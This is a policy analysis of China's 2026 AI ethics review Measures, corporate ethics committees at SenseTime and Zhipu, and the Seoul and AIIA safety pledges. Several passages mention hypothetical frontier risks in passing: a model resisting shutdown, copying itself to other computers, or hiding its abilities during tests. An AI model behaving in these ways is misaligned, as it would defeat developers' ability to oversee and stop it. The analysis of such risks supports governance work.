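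A company that builds a model only for its own staff has no public service to file, so it probably can't use a filing to avoid the panel. It would need the panel only if the model fell into one of the three listed categories.

### What the filing checks

Whether the waiver weakens oversight depends on what the filing tests. The question bank that Concordia AI described covers discrimination as well as political content. Ethics review also covers discrimination, so a filing probably includes some check on ethics, as Article 26 requires.

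China's final safety standard for generative AI services also covers training data. According to a research note accompanying CSET's translation, *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, the standard sets out detailed procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of the data unless the developer has explicit permission. CSET doubts that regulators can enforce the stricter parts while Chinese companies are competing fiercely and releasing new models quickly.

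The filing has one clear advantage over the expert panel, which is that officials can try the actual model instead of reading a committee's opinion of a plan. But a chatbot that refuses every banned political question and treats every ethnic group fairly could still help a skilled user break into a network. Officials would learn little about that ability from a question bank of the kind Concordia describes.

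None of the 37 articles of the 2026 Measures requires companies to submit proof of ethics review when they file an algorithm, although Geopolitechs says this is required. Under Article 26, the closest provision, a filing can instead excuse a company from part of the ethics procedure. The CAC's filing rules or a provincial office might still require such proof.

Its commentary also describes a mandatory human override for the algorithms that manage drivers and food couriers. The Measures require committees to check whether there are safeguards against algorithmic exploitation and whether users can intervene, but they do not mention ride-hailing or food delivery, or require an override for any particular industry.

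Both errors overstate how closely the state has tied ethics review to product regulation. Under the Measures alone, the ethics committee and the CAC can each decide without seeing the other's work. If filing required proof of review, the CAC could keep a chatbot off the market because the company's ethics committee had done a poor job.

### Registration and penalties

A company must register a new committee within 30 days on a national platform run by the Ministry of Science and Technology, giving its members, charter and working rules. It must also register each high-risk project within 30 days of approval. By 31 March each year it must report on the committee's work and on the progress of those projects.

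These records could reveal a lot about how companies run their committees, but the articles on registration do not require anyone to publish them. MOST must share the AI records with the other departments concerned. The 2023 Measures say that the system and procedures of ethics review should be public, which gives outsiders some reason to expect access to a committee's rules but not to its decisions.

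The 2026 Measures set no fines of their own. Article 32 refers violations to existing laws and names four, on cybersecurity, data security, personal information, and scientific and technological progress. The 2025 draft named only the last of these. The 2023 Measures are more specific about what counts as a violation. Their list includes starting a project without approval, going beyond what the committee approved, forging documents, obstructing a review, and starting a high-risk project without the expert panel's approval where the rules require it.

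Companies have the main responsibility for investigating internal violations. If the company itself is suspected, the body that oversees it investigates or, where there is none, the provincial science department does. The province probably investigates most private technology companies, but it may also have good reason to want a large local employer to succeed.

Three of the four named laws deal with networks and data. Regulators would therefore have several grounds to penalize a company that skipped its review and then leaked personal information. The consequences are less clear for a company that handled all its data correctly but skipped the review of a model that could provide dangerous biological information. The law on scientific progress would be the most likely basis for action, but the Measures don't indicate how severe the penalty would be.

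### Which frontier risks the criteria reach

Controllability is the criterion closest to frontier safety. A model that ignored a user's instruction to stop would fail the requirement that users can intervene in its basic operations. A model that behaved well in tests but badly in unfamiliar conditions could fail on robustness. The committee can also ask for a monitoring plan and an explanation of how the company would handle an emergency.

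However, Article 15 is about *users'* control over a product. The hardest cases in frontier safety concern whether the developer could shut down a model that was copying itself to other computers, or would notice a model hiding its abilities during tests. Neither case appears in the article. A cautious committee could consider both under controllability, but another could approve the same project after checking only that the product has a stop button.

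The broader reading has some official support. 中国电子信息产业发展研究院, an institute under MIIT, listed loss of control among five kinds of ethical risk from AI in its *人工智能伦理风险与治理研究* (2025). The first AI Safety Governance Framework had also put runaway AI under ethics. Members of a company committee could cite either document if a project team told them the subject was outside their remit.

The Measures apply less clearly to weapons and cyberattacks. Both threaten life and public order, which the Measures cover, and a committee must weigh a project's risks against its benefits. But the final version weakened the list of application materials. The 2025 draft required an assessment of risks from "the intended use, misuse, and abuse of AI technology", while the 2026 Measures require an assessment of risks from its *expected* application.

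A project team could leave the risk of someone using its chatbot to make a virus out of the assessment and still answer the question in the Measures, because no company expects its customers to do that. The committee could ask for more, since the Measures list only the main materials required and the team must plan for any ethical risks that may arise. The change is still a loss for frontier safety, because misuse covers most of the ways a model could help someone cause a catastrophe.

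The high-risk list has a similar gap. It classifies projects by their social effects and where they will be used, with no entry for very capable general models and no threshold based on computing power or test results. A chatbot is on the list because it can influence opinion. An autonomous system that ran part of a power grid would probably qualify under the third entry, but a model that was unusually good at finding software flaws might not qualify until someone put it to a use the list covers.

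Ethics review suits frontier safety better than the filing does in one respect. It applies to research and development, so it can cover a model that the company has not released and may never release. A company could use it to require tests for dangerous capabilities during training and to stop the project if the results were bad. The law gives the committee enough power to do this, but the company decides whether to appoint members with the expertise and inclination to do so.

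TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0 would fill much of the gap if companies followed it. It calls for developers to adopt countermeasures against every risk in its catalogue, from bias to models that escape human control. But the framework is voluntary, so a company that ignores it does not break the 2026 Measures. The simplest way to connect the two would be for an ethics committee to use the framework's list of risks as its checklist for controllability, which the Measures allow but do not require.

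### The 2026 pilot

MIIT announced a pilot of the new system on 9 May 2026. The pilot would run from 1 June to 30 November, according to *MIIT Launched Pilot Program for AI Ethics Review* (2026) by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. Each participating province was to nominate one or two cities. Xinhua reported that the pilot would start in provinces and other regions that already had national AI pilot zones.

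The cities had to help set up committees and service centres, carry out reviews, and send organisations that had no committee to a local centre. The programme's planned outputs included more than five technical standards and a database of ethics risk cases. MIIT would check progress every month. At the end, the cities would submit reports, and the best performers could expect publicity, favourable policies and money.

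The regulatory news service MLex, in *China to start pilot AI-ethics review across key industries in June* (2026), described the pilot as requiring companies and research institutions to carry out reviews. That legal duty was already in force nationwide. The pilot gave local governments a reason to make the duty work in practice, and because its rewards went to regions, officials had an incentive to report plenty of activity.

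SESEC reports that one of its targets was for provincial authorities to conduct at least three expert reviews of high-risk projects in the six months. Such projects had needed expert re-examination since December 2023 unless a waiver applied. Given such a low target in 2026, expert reviews of AI projects had probably been rare, and the waiver may be one reason.

On 26 August, MIIT told a press conference that it was organising ethics reviews and services in several cities. *工信部：正在组织多个城市开展人工智能伦理审查* (姜, 2026) gives no figures for projects reviewed, changed or rejected. At the same event, the ministry promised to share information about AI safety risks, build a database of security flaws in AI products, and support research on aligning models with human values so that people stay in control of AI. The ministry in charge of AI ethics review therefore also regards human control as part of its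 job, though it presented that work as a separate programme of monitoring and technical research.

The pilot period ended on 30 November. The number of approvals in the cities' closing reports will be a poor measure of the quality of the reviews, since a committee can approve many harmless projects quickly. Rejections, required changes and the reasons for them would be more useful, especially if any concerned a general-purpose model. New entries on the high-risk list would also be useful, because MIIT planned to use the expert reviews to update it.

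## Ethics committees and safety teams inside the companies

Chinese law lets an ethics committee stop an AI project, but each company chooses who sits on its committee. SenseTime has one committee that oversees nearly everything it calls AI ethics and governance, including its rules for large models. Zhipu has an ethics committee that approves models and a second committee for security and compliance. In describing these committees, neither company mentions a team that tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or could escape human control.

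### SenseTime's committee

SenseTime set up its AI Ethics and Governance Committee in January 2020, almost four years before the legal duty to have one took effect. According to SenseTime's *“平衡发展”的人工智能治理白皮书* (2022), a white paper on its approach to governance, the committee then had four members from inside the company and two from outside. Their backgrounds were in technology, engineering, law and ethics. SenseTime named co-founder Yang Fan as an inside member but did not name the outside members.

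Zhang Wang, a vice-president of SenseTime, chaired its ethics committee in 2022 and still held the post in December 2025. Zhang also signed the opening letter of *商汤科技AI伦理与治理宣传手册* (2025), a brochure about the company's ethics work. A senior executive can get the attention of product teams that might ignore a compliance officer. But a vice-president also has a stake in the company's sales, and the brochure does not explain what happens if Zhang and the chief executive disagree about a product.

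SenseTime's committee sets policy and makes the major decisions, a secretariat runs its daily work, and specialist groups carry out projects. The committee's organisation chart in SenseTime's sustainability report for 2025 includes ethical review, information security, standard setting and public relations. The inclusion of information security is some evidence that SenseTime treats ethics and safety together. Because the chart also includes public relations, there is reason to read the committee's publications with care.

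SenseTime's board has a corporate governance committee that oversees environmental, social and governance (ESG) matters, and the company's ESG strategy includes AI ethics. Xue Lan, an independent director, chairs the committee, according to SenseTime's *Annual Report 2025*. In 2021 MERICS listed Xue as a member of the science ministry's AI governance committee and as director of a Tsinghua University institute on the global governance of AI. SenseTime became a vice-chair of that institute's cooperation council the same year, so Xue and the company also had a working relationship outside the board.

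Outsiders have checked the committee's work at least twice. SenseTime's *Sustainability Report 2024* describes a third-party audit of the company's ethics system, review platform, review projects and review standards. SenseTime revised the committee's charter in the same year. It promised to improve its process in light of the audit, but its account does not name the auditor or identify any faults.

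The second check was a certification pilot run by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the market regulator. SenseTime was among the first AI companies invited and says it passed in January 2025. The certificate covers the committee's management system, so it is decent evidence that the committee has members, rules and records, but weaker evidence that it makes good decisions.

### From proposal to decision

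SenseTime describes its review as a series of exchanges between a product team and ethics staff. The company sells medical AI, so suppose a team wants to build a chatbot that advises hospital patients. The team would open a ticket on an internal platform and fill in a self-assessment covering the product from design to operation. Ethics staff would then read the assessment and give the product one of five grades.

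| Grade | Products it covers | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | No machine learning or AI function | No ethics review |
| E1 | No significant effect on safety, rights, fair markets or the environment | Mostly self-assessment |
| E2 | Indirect or potentially important effects on them | Specialised assessment, with checks on some products after launch |
| E3 | Direct effects on them | Strict review throughout, with checks on every product after launch |
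| E4 | Conflicts with the law or SenseTime's principles | The team must redesign or abandon it |

The patient chatbot would probably get an E3, because bad advice could directly harm someone. The ethics staff return the grade with a list of the information they will need once the team has built the product. When the chatbot is ready for release, the team reopens the ticket and supplies that information for the ethics staff to review. The team may release the chatbot if it passes; otherwise, the team must fix the problem or provide more evidence and go through the review again.

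The ethics staff follow up after launch. The team gives them documents and may have to arrange contact with customers or users. SenseTime says it uses what it learns to revise the product and the review standards.

This design is sensible because it puts most of the effort into the riskiest products and includes a review once there is something to test. SenseTime says that it can also reject a proposal, halt a project under way or withdraw a product already on sale. However, it describes this as a power of the company and does not specify whether the ethics staff can use it against the wishes of a senior manager.

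The grade is the weakest point because it depends on what the product team writes in its first form. A team that overlooks a serious risk could receive an E1 grade and then do most of the checking itself. SenseTime has tried to reduce this danger by appointing ethics contacts inside its business units. Since 2019 it has also kept a library of more than a hundred good and bad cases from around the world, which should help reviewers recognise familiar problems. Neither measure would help much with a risk that has not appeared in a product before.

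SenseTime's accounts of how it reviews low-risk products are not entirely consistent. In 2022 the company stated that all its AI products had to pass through the review platform at the proposal, release and operating stages. The flowchart in its 2025 brochure still shows low-risk (E1) products going to the ethics staff before release, but the accompanying text says that these products go through self-checks. Perhaps the staff only briefly review the self-checks.

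The brochure doesn't give the number of products reviewed, sent back or rejected. SenseTime lists publishing a report on its ethics reviews as a goal for 2026 and 2027. Until it does, outsiders can't tell whether any product has ever received an E4. SenseTime does publish unflattering figures on other subjects, such as the one corruption lawsuit against the company and its employees that its 2024 sustainability report discloses.

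A detailed case would help almost as much as a count. SenseTime's 2022 white paper ends with a chess-playing robot for children. It combines computer vision with a mechanical arm and sits on a desk at home, so its reviewers must have had questions about privacy and injury. The white paper describes the robot's looks, chess lessons and benefits for family life, but does not give its grade or mention any changes that reviewers requested.

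### How far the committee reaches into frontier safety

SenseTime's ethics committee deals with large models. Its annual report for 2023, *商汤大模型伦理原则与实践白皮书*, is a white paper on the ethics of these models and calls managing the risks of generative AI an urgent task. The company's ethics rules also include regulations on the safe management of large models. Under the grading scheme, a direct effect on public safety is enough for an E3 grade, so a reviewer worried that a model could break into networks would have grounds for a strict review.

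But the safety that SenseTime describes is mostly of another kind. The large-model regulations set red lines on data compliance and the content of answers. In the 2025 brochure, SenseTime sorts the risks of AI into three groups:

- data risks, such as invasion of privacy and poor-quality training data;
- algorithm risks, such as decisions that nobody can explain and parameters that someone steals or alters;
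- application risks, such as discrimination, manipulation of users and job losses.

The list does not include help with weapons or a model that resists shutdown. In a later chapter on future challenges, SenseTime warns that misuse of large models could grow exponentially, but its examples are misleading content and harmful influence on users. It also admits there that existing ethics tests do not fully cover the new risks. Its design principles call for effective human intervention "in specific scenarios", which would suit a car or a medical device better than a model that hides its abilities.

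SenseTime's technical tests have a similar limit: unlike frontier safety tests, they do not measure how much a model could help an attacker. In 2022 the company described a "health check" that measured how often an attacker could fool a model with altered images, extract information about its training data or exploit a hidden backdoor. The checks covered attackers who know the model's inner workings and attackers who can only send it queries. A company that sells facial recognition needs these tests.

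In 2022, SenseTime also divided this work among several groups. An information security committee assessed privacy and algorithm security, another committee protected data and personal information, and a working group graded algorithms by features such as number of users and influence on behaviour. A separate group reviewed products for ethical risks. In the same white paper, SenseTime said that AI governance often overlaps with existing security and data units, which makes responsibilities hard to separate, and that business teams may take ethics less seriously when they see no short-term benefit. Both remarks were about companies in general, but SenseTime's own structure had the same overlap.

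SenseTime therefore has the strongest claim to having a single body for ethics and safety, if safety means privacy, security, reliability and acceptable content. The committee also has the authority to cover frontier safety, but it has no published test or threshold for it.

### Zhipu's two committees

Zhipu should be the most likely company to have a frontier safety team, since it signed the international Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024. It listed in Hong Kong in early 2026, and its board approved its first *Environmental, Social and Governance Report* (2026) that March. The report describes a Science and Technology Ethics (Review) Committee with overall responsibility for reviewing models, writing the rules and overseeing research and development from start to finish. The name matches the official term for the committees that the law requires, so Zhipu probably set it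 up, or at least named it, with that duty in mind.

The committee reviews a model before development and again before the service launches. Zhipu also has rules for updating and retiring models. This arrangement suits frontier safety better than SenseTime's in one respect, because it starts with the model rather than the product. A model that can find serious software flaws has that ability whether Zhipu sells it as a coding assistant or a customer service agent.

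The controls Zhipu lists around these reviews deal mainly with content. During training, it removes personal information and unsuitable material, and it gives more weight to text from mainstream media to reinforce "positive values". Staff who label data follow rules based on the Party's "core socialist values". Once the model is running, Zhipu checks its output against a database of more than 500,000 sensitive terms and makes the model refuse some questions. An internal "Blue Team" attacks the system to look for weaknesses. Zhipu mentions this team as part of controlling what the model generates, though such a team could also test for dangerous capabilities.

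Zhipu has a separate Security, Compliance and Technical Assurance Committee, with sub-committees for information security, data security and personal information. Each business line has a liaison who works with the committee. Zhipu trained these liaisons in privacy checks for mobile apps in February 2025 and in data security that August. In November it rehearsed its response to four kinds of attack on its own systems: a data breach, tampering with core data, a database intrusion and phishing.

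The two committees' duties overlap. Both have rules on algorithm security, and the ethics committee's work before a launch includes an emergency plan for security incidents. Zhipu does not name the chair or members of either committee in its written account, so the same people could sit on both. It also presents the two subjects to investors as a single item, "Science and Technology Ethics and AI Security," in its list of 22 important ESG topics.

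The report does cover some frontier risks under information security. Zhipu says it filters content to stop people from using its models for terrorism or cyberattacks. It also uses reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, to keep the output in line with human values. Its "red lines" forbid using its technology in lethal autonomous weapons or in surveillance that invades citizens' privacy.

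These red lines restrict what customers may do, but do not specify a level of ability at which Zhipu would hold back a model. Zhipu enforces them through user agreements and technical restrictions, which may not be enough for its main business. About 74% of its 2025 revenue came from running models on customers' own infrastructure, according to *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, an analysis by Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) for the research group Epoch AI. Zhipu also releases some models for anyone to download. Its term filters and round-the-clock monitoring are likely to have much less effect on models that run on other people's computers.

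The review before launch is therefore Zhipu's best chance to catch a dangerous ability in a model. In its accounts of ethics and information security, the company does not name anyone in charge of testing for such abilities or say how many models its ethics committee has reviewed or refused.

### MiniMax, Tencent and Megvii

MiniMax is the other young model developer with shares in Hong Kong. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) lists board committees for audit, remuneration, nomination and corporate governance. None has ethics or safety in its name. The Chinese edition, *2025年度報告* (2026), shows that Zhu Huaxing chairs the corporate governance committee and that all three of its members are independent directors.

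That list shows at most that MiniMax's board has no separate committee for AI safety. It is weak evidence about who reviews the company's models. SenseTime's board has no AI ethics committee either, because its ethics committee is a management body. A corporate governance committee could also take responsibility for AI risks, as SenseTime's does through its oversight of ESG.

MiniMax probably needs an ethics committee for its companion app alone, whatever it does about frontier risks. The app, Talkie, is one of the consumer products that brought in around 70% of the company's revenue in both 2024 and 2025, according to Wu and colleagues. An AI companion that strongly affects its users' emotions would fit the first entry on the government's high-risk list. MiniMax earned 73% of its 2025 revenue abroad, but the Chinese rules apply to research and development in China, where it has its headquarters.

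The technical managers on Tencent's responsible AI committee may have the expertise to understand tests of a model's abilities. They may also run the teams whose models the committee judges, so their independence depends on who the members are.

Megvii's committee is the clearest example of why an organisation chart is not enough to show that oversight works. Megvii said the committee would make recommendations to the board, based on internal investigations and a whistleblower procedure. This design is stronger than most because an employee could raise a concern that a product team had left out of its form. But one of the international members Megvii listed said he had never joined, and MERICS could not establish in 2021 whether the committee had changed anything. His statement does not show that the other members were inactive.

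### The companies compared

The table applies the tests of people and procedure. "Unknown" means that the evidence is too thin for a result in either direction.

| Company | Ethics body | Frontier safety lead | Same people? | Same procedure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SenseTime | Committee since 2020, with Zhang Wang as chair and some outside members | Not disclosed in its ethics brochure | Mostly yes, for ethics and ordinary model safety | One review for products, with no test for severe risks described |
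| Zhipu | Ethics (Review) Committee; its written account names no chair | None named in its accounts of ethics and security | Two committees, possibly with shared members | Ethics committee approves models; no test for severe risks described |
| MiniMax | None at board level | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Tencent | Technical managers lead responsible AI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Megvii | Committee announced by 2019; one listed member denied joining | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

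The table omits Alibaba, Ant Group, Baidu and DeepSeek because these records are not enough to determine whether they meet either test. These companies may still have a committee or a safety team.

SenseTime comes closest to having one body for both ethics and safety. Zhipu has an ethics committee and a separate security committee, although the first does not clearly rank above the second. Zhipu also fits a third arrangement fairly well, content compliance with no visible frontier safety team, since a company can have two committees and still spend most of its effort on what its chatbot says.

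For frontier safety, whether a company has one committee or two may matter less than whether either has people who can test a model for severe risks. If SenseTime hired three specialists in biological and cyber risks, its existing review could use their results before each release. Zhipu could do the same when it approves models. The best practical argument for using the ethics procedure is that neither company would need a new committee.

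### What the new rules change

SenseTime's committee predates the law and may have had to adapt to it. In 2022 it reported six members, one fewer than the law now requires. SenseTime has since revised the committee's charter and passed the certification pilot, so it has probably added members, though its brochure gives no current total. It needed to change little about the committee's expertise, since the members' mix of backgrounds was already close to the one in the 2026 Measures.

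SenseTime's procedure may need more work to meet the legal requirements. The company says its ethics staff grade and clear products, but does not mention a committee vote. The law requires a meeting and a vote for an ordinary review, and two committee members even for a simplified one. A self-assessment by the team that built an E1 product would not be enough if the product poses any ethical risk covered by the Measures.

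The law also covers research, but SenseTime's published process starts when someone proposes a product. A research group could therefore train a powerful model with no product in mind and not have to open a ticket for review. This gap matters for frontier safety because people inside a company can use a model, or lose control of it, before customers see it. Zhipu requires its committee to approve a model before development, which should avoid the problem.

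Both companies' detailed accounts describe 2025, before the Measures took effect in March 2026, so they can't show how either committee has changed since then. Both committees seem to be active. Zhipu described its committee in the present tense in its 2026 report, and SenseTime's web page *AI Ethics and Governance* still presents its committee as part of the company's current work.

Geopolitechs argues that the new rules move China from regulating content and security towards an "auditable" system of ethical compliance. Whether the system can be audited in practice will depend on the committees' records. SenseTime's ticket system should leave a record of who graded a product, what the reviewers asked for and how the team responded. An inspector could learn more from a sample of these tickets than from the company's brochures.

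### What job advertisements show

Companies usually have to recruit to build a safety team, so job advertisements could reveal safety work that annual reports omit. In June 2026 Wu and colleagues examined 1,604 postings at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Zhipu, ByteDance and Alibaba. They sorted the companies' work into eight areas, including coding, robotics and voice, but not safety. Their article doesn't discuss safety roles, so it doesn't establish whether any were advertised.

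Their results are more useful on ethics. Every company except Moonshot advertised a job related to role-play or AI companions. These products can make users emotionally dependent, so at least five of the six companies were hiring for work that an ethics committee should examine.

The Chinese companies' postings for technical jobs also required little experience, an average of 1.6 years compared with 5.5 years at leading American laboratories. The Chinese average is 3.4 years among postings that state a figure. Wu and colleagues did not measure safety jobs separately, but if those jobs follow the same pattern, many of the people testing models will be early in their careers. They may be excellent at finding problems, but a recent graduate will have more difficulty than a senior engineer in persuading managers to delay a launch.

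Job advertisements are also limited as evidence because they show vacancies rather than staff, and a company can fill a small team by moving people from other work. DeepSeek had only 47 postings in total, and a safety group of four or five people there could easily go a year without advertising.

The parent company may also do the hiring. Wu and colleagues point out that Alibaba's Qwen team and ByteDance's Seed team may leave sales and marketing to their parent companies, and they could do the same with safety and compliance. A search for *anquan* would also turn up content moderators and network security engineers. An advertisement for someone to measure how much a model helps with a cyberattack would be much better evidence, especially if it named the manager who would receive the results.

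Interviews with staff could answer questions that advertisements cannot. At SenseTime, the most useful question would be whether a senior manager has ever released a product over a reviewer's objection. At Zhipu, it would be whether the ethics committee receives the Blue Team's results before approving a model.

### Problems with the companies' own figures

Most of the evidence about these committees comes from the companies themselves, and some of their figures are less reliable than they appear. Zhipu reports 937 employees and 37,480 attendances at 40 training sessions in 2025. The attendance figure is exactly 937 multiplied by 40, so either every employee attended every session, in a year when 445 people left the company, or someone calculated the figure instead of counting attendance. A footnote gives the number of permanent staff as 1,094, which would make the attendance figure wrong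 in either case.

This was general training, and the mistake, if it is one, may be innocent. But the board approved the report that contains the figure. In the same report, Zhipu states that its committee subjects every stage of development to "rigorous ethical review", which is much harder to check than a headcount.

Awards are not much better as evidence. In 2024 the AIIA's working group on science and technology ethics named SenseTime an outstanding member, the same year SenseTime became one of the group's deputy leaders. In 2025 Zhang became co-leader of a national group that writes standards for AI governance. Such groups benefit from practical experience, and SenseTime has more of it than most companies, but the chair of SenseTime's ethics committee is helping to write standards by which others may judge that committee.

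## What the frontier safety pledges say

SenseTime and Zhipu describe no test for severe risks in their accounts of their ethics committees, yet both have signed a pledge on AI safety. The pledges differ in what they require. Companies that sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments promise to set limits on severe risk and to stop work on any model that cannot stay within them. Sixteen companies made these commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and three Chinese companies have now signed them. Seventeen Chinese companies signed the AIIA's Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments in December 2024, which contain no promise to set such limits or stop work. The AIIA text originally mentioned bias and loss of control in the same sentence, but a 2025 revision removed both.

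### The alliance's 2019 ethics pledge

The AIIA published its draft Joint Pledge on AI Industry Self-Discipline on 31 May 2019 and took comments until the end of June. CAICT had led the alliance's founding in October 2017. According to DigiChina, the alliance had more than 250 regular members by the time of the draft, and its vice-chairs included Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei.

Most of the 18 articles deal with ordinary ethical subjects. Under them, companies would protect privacy, explain how their systems reach decisions, and make clear who is responsible when something goes wrong. Article 9 is more specific than most company principles of the time because it calls for continual testing of algorithms for discrimination by race, gender, nationality, age or religion.

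Under Article 5, companies would make sure that people can supervise a system and promptly take it over, to avoid "the negative effects of loss of system control". The drafters may have had factory equipment or driverless cars in mind, not a model that resists shutdown. Still, neither the 2024 safety pledge nor its 2025 revision includes a promise that people will be able to take over a system.

The alliance's 2019 draft covered bias, privacy and human control, as well as ethical reviews in Article 10. It did not set a level of risk at which a company should stop, or ask companies to put anyone in charge of that decision. DigiChina could not tell whether every member would sign the final version.

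### The Seoul Commitments

The British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul Commitments on 21 May 2024. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the first 16 signatories, which included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) quotes Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, on the need to "align AI systems with human values and ethical standards". But the commitments themselves do not mention ethics, bias or fairness. The closest they come is a promise to prioritise research on "societal risks".

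The full text, the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), sets out a procedure with four main steps:

1. The company assesses the risks of a frontier model before deploying it and, as appropriate, before and during training.
2. It sets thresholds at which a severe risk would be "intolerable" unless the company adequately reduced it, and monitors how close the model is to them.
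3. It explains how it will keep risks below the thresholds, for example by changing the model's behaviour or by protecting its weights (the trained parameters) from theft.
4. It sets out what it will do if a model reaches a threshold. It may continue only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. If no safeguard can achieve that, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

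Each company also promised to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The company has to explain how it chose its thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government "as appropriate", which for Zhipu would mean a Chinese agency. A footnote adds that it should be possible to assess whether a model has crossed a threshold.

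The pledges don't define "severe" or list any harms, so a company could publish a framework that covers cyberattacks and omits biological weapons. Each company judges for itself whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and it can change its approach later if it publicly explains why.

The definition of frontier AI is another weak point. It covers general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". Under this wording, a developer whose best model trailed the leaders by several months could argue that the commitments did not apply to it, even though that would make its signature almost worthless.

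MiniMax and 01.AI joined the list of signatories on 7 February 2025, together with the American companies Nvidia and Magic AI, MLex (2025) reported. The organisers quietly updated the list on the official website, according to Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*. The new signatories' safety frameworks were due at the Paris summit, which opened three days after they joined. AI Frontiers reported that none of the three Chinese signatories had fulfilled the commitments by October 2025.

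### The AIIA's six commitments

The AIIA's pledge followed on 24 December 2024. In Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025), the organisation called it the strongest collective position that Chinese industry had yet taken on AI safety. The English text, the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024), has six parts:

- **Organisation.** Name a leader responsible for AI safety, set up specialised teams, and manage risks throughout a system's development and use.
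- **Testing.** Red-team models before releasing or updating them, which means attacking them deliberately to find their weaknesses.
- **Data.** Protect training data against poisoning, in which someone plants false or harmful examples, and keep business secrets and users' information from leaking.
- **Infrastructure.** Monitor hardware and software, carry out regular penetration tests (simulated break-ins), and prepare for security incidents.
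- **Transparency.** Disclose safety measures and tell the public about a model's capabilities, limitations and potential risks.
- **Research.** Study the risks of frontier applications, share the findings, and develop AI that helps with pressing social problems.

Commitment I comes closest to setting a threshold. In it, companies promise to "define realistic safety risk baselines". They choose the baselines themselves and don't have to publish them, explain them or consult anyone. The text doesn't specify what happens if a model falls short. "Baseline" could mean a limit on how dangerous a model may be, but in computer security it often means a minimum set of protections, which a company can put in place however capable the model is.

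The Chinese wording is no stricter than the English. The 2025 version keeps this promise, and the Chinese phrase translated as "realistic" is 符合实际需求, or "in line with actual needs". A company that sees no need to measure whether its model could help with a weapon could set baselines that leave this out.

Commitment II is firmer about when to test than about what to test for. For large models, companies promise to focus on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. This testing would be a good way to find out whether a medical chatbot gives unsafe advice, but it would probably not reveal whether the same model could help someone design a virus unless the red team chose to test for that.

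The AIIA text is better than the Seoul text in some respects. Its promises on data and infrastructure are much more detailed, although the companies were already subject to Chinese laws on data security, cybersecurity and personal information. It also requires "appropriate safety measures for open-source initiatives", a subject the Seoul Commitments don't mention. Several of the signatories release models for anyone to download, and they cannot recall a model once people have copies. But each company again decides which measures are appropriate.

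The AIIA Commitments also have a wider scope. They apply to AI models in general, so a signatory can't avoid them by arguing that its model is behind the frontier.

### The 2025 revision

CAICT's president, Yu Xiaohui, presented a revised text, the China Artificial Intelligence Security and Safety Commitments Framework, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 26 July 2025. Representatives of Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and an MIIT research institute took part in the release. 安全内参 (2025), a Chinese cybersecurity news site, published CAICT's announcement and the text in Chinese and English.

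The first five commitments are nearly unchanged. The most visible difference is in the English translation, where "safety teams" becomes "security and safety teams", with similar changes throughout. The Chinese title still uses the single word *anquan*, which can mean either safety or security, so a reader of the English version could mistake a new translation for a new policy.

Commitment VI has new wording on frontier risks, and Commitment VII is entirely new. Commitment VII covers international cooperation, including the exchange of experience in assessing and controlling risks. It also covers public education, skills training and "bridging the global intelligence divide". These last three topics belong with "tech for good", and the alliance's 2019 draft had similar articles on education and on sharing the benefits of AI.

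It is harder to tell who made the promises in the 2025 text than in the 2024 text, which ends with a list of companies. The 2025 text is in the name of the members of the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network that presents itself as China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Concordia AI lists only universities, research laboratories and think tanks as founding members, with no commercial developers such as Alibaba or DeepSeek. CAICT promised to work with "signatory companies" on disclosure and testing, but its announcement does not name them.

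The month before, Carnegie Endowment researchers had suggested that the Shanghai conference would be an early test of how seriously China's leaders took frontier safety and whether concrete commitments would follow. By that standard the result was modest, because the revision added a promise about misuse but no threshold or duty to stop.

### The texts side by side

| Subject | Seoul Commitments, 2024 | AIIA Commitments, 2024 | 2025 Commitments Framework |
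|---|---|---|---|
| Safety team | Assigned roles and sufficient resources; no team specified | A named leader and specialised teams | Same as AIIA 2024 |
| Red-teaming | Internal and external, for "severe and novel threats" | Before release or update, with a focus on general abilities and ordinary uses | Same as AIIA 2024 |
| Data security | No separate promise on training or user data | Protection against poisoning, leaks and unauthorised access | Same as AIIA 2024 |
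| Infrastructure | Protection of unreleased model weights from theft and insiders | Monitoring, penetration tests and incident plans | Same as AIIA 2024 |
| Open-source releases | Not mentioned | "Appropriate" measures | Same as AIIA 2024 |
| Transparency | A published safety framework; reports on capabilities and limits | Disclosure of safety measures, capabilities, limits and risks | Same as AIIA 2024 |
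| Thresholds | Set by the company, with reasons and examples | "Realistic" baselines set by the company | Same as AIIA 2024 |
| Duty to halt | Yes, if safeguards cannot keep risk below a threshold | None | None |
| Frontier risks named | None; "severe risks" in general | Bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" | Misuse in high-risk settings |

The last three rows matter a lot if, for example, a company finds that its new open-weight model gives a novice real help in making a dangerous virus and that users can easily remove the safeguards. If the company has signed the Seoul Commitments and set a threshold for biological risk, it must compare the model with that threshold. If the model exceeds the threshold and no safeguard works, the company has promised not to release the model.

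A company that had signed only the AIIA Commitments would have to record the risk, follow its own procedure for reducing it, take "appropriate" measures for an open release and warn the public. It could then publish the model without breaking the pledge, though its managers might well decide to hold the model back.

The contrast depends on the Seoul signatory having published a framework with a biological threshold. Without that threshold, the company would have nothing definite to compare the model with.

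### Bias, loss of control and misuse

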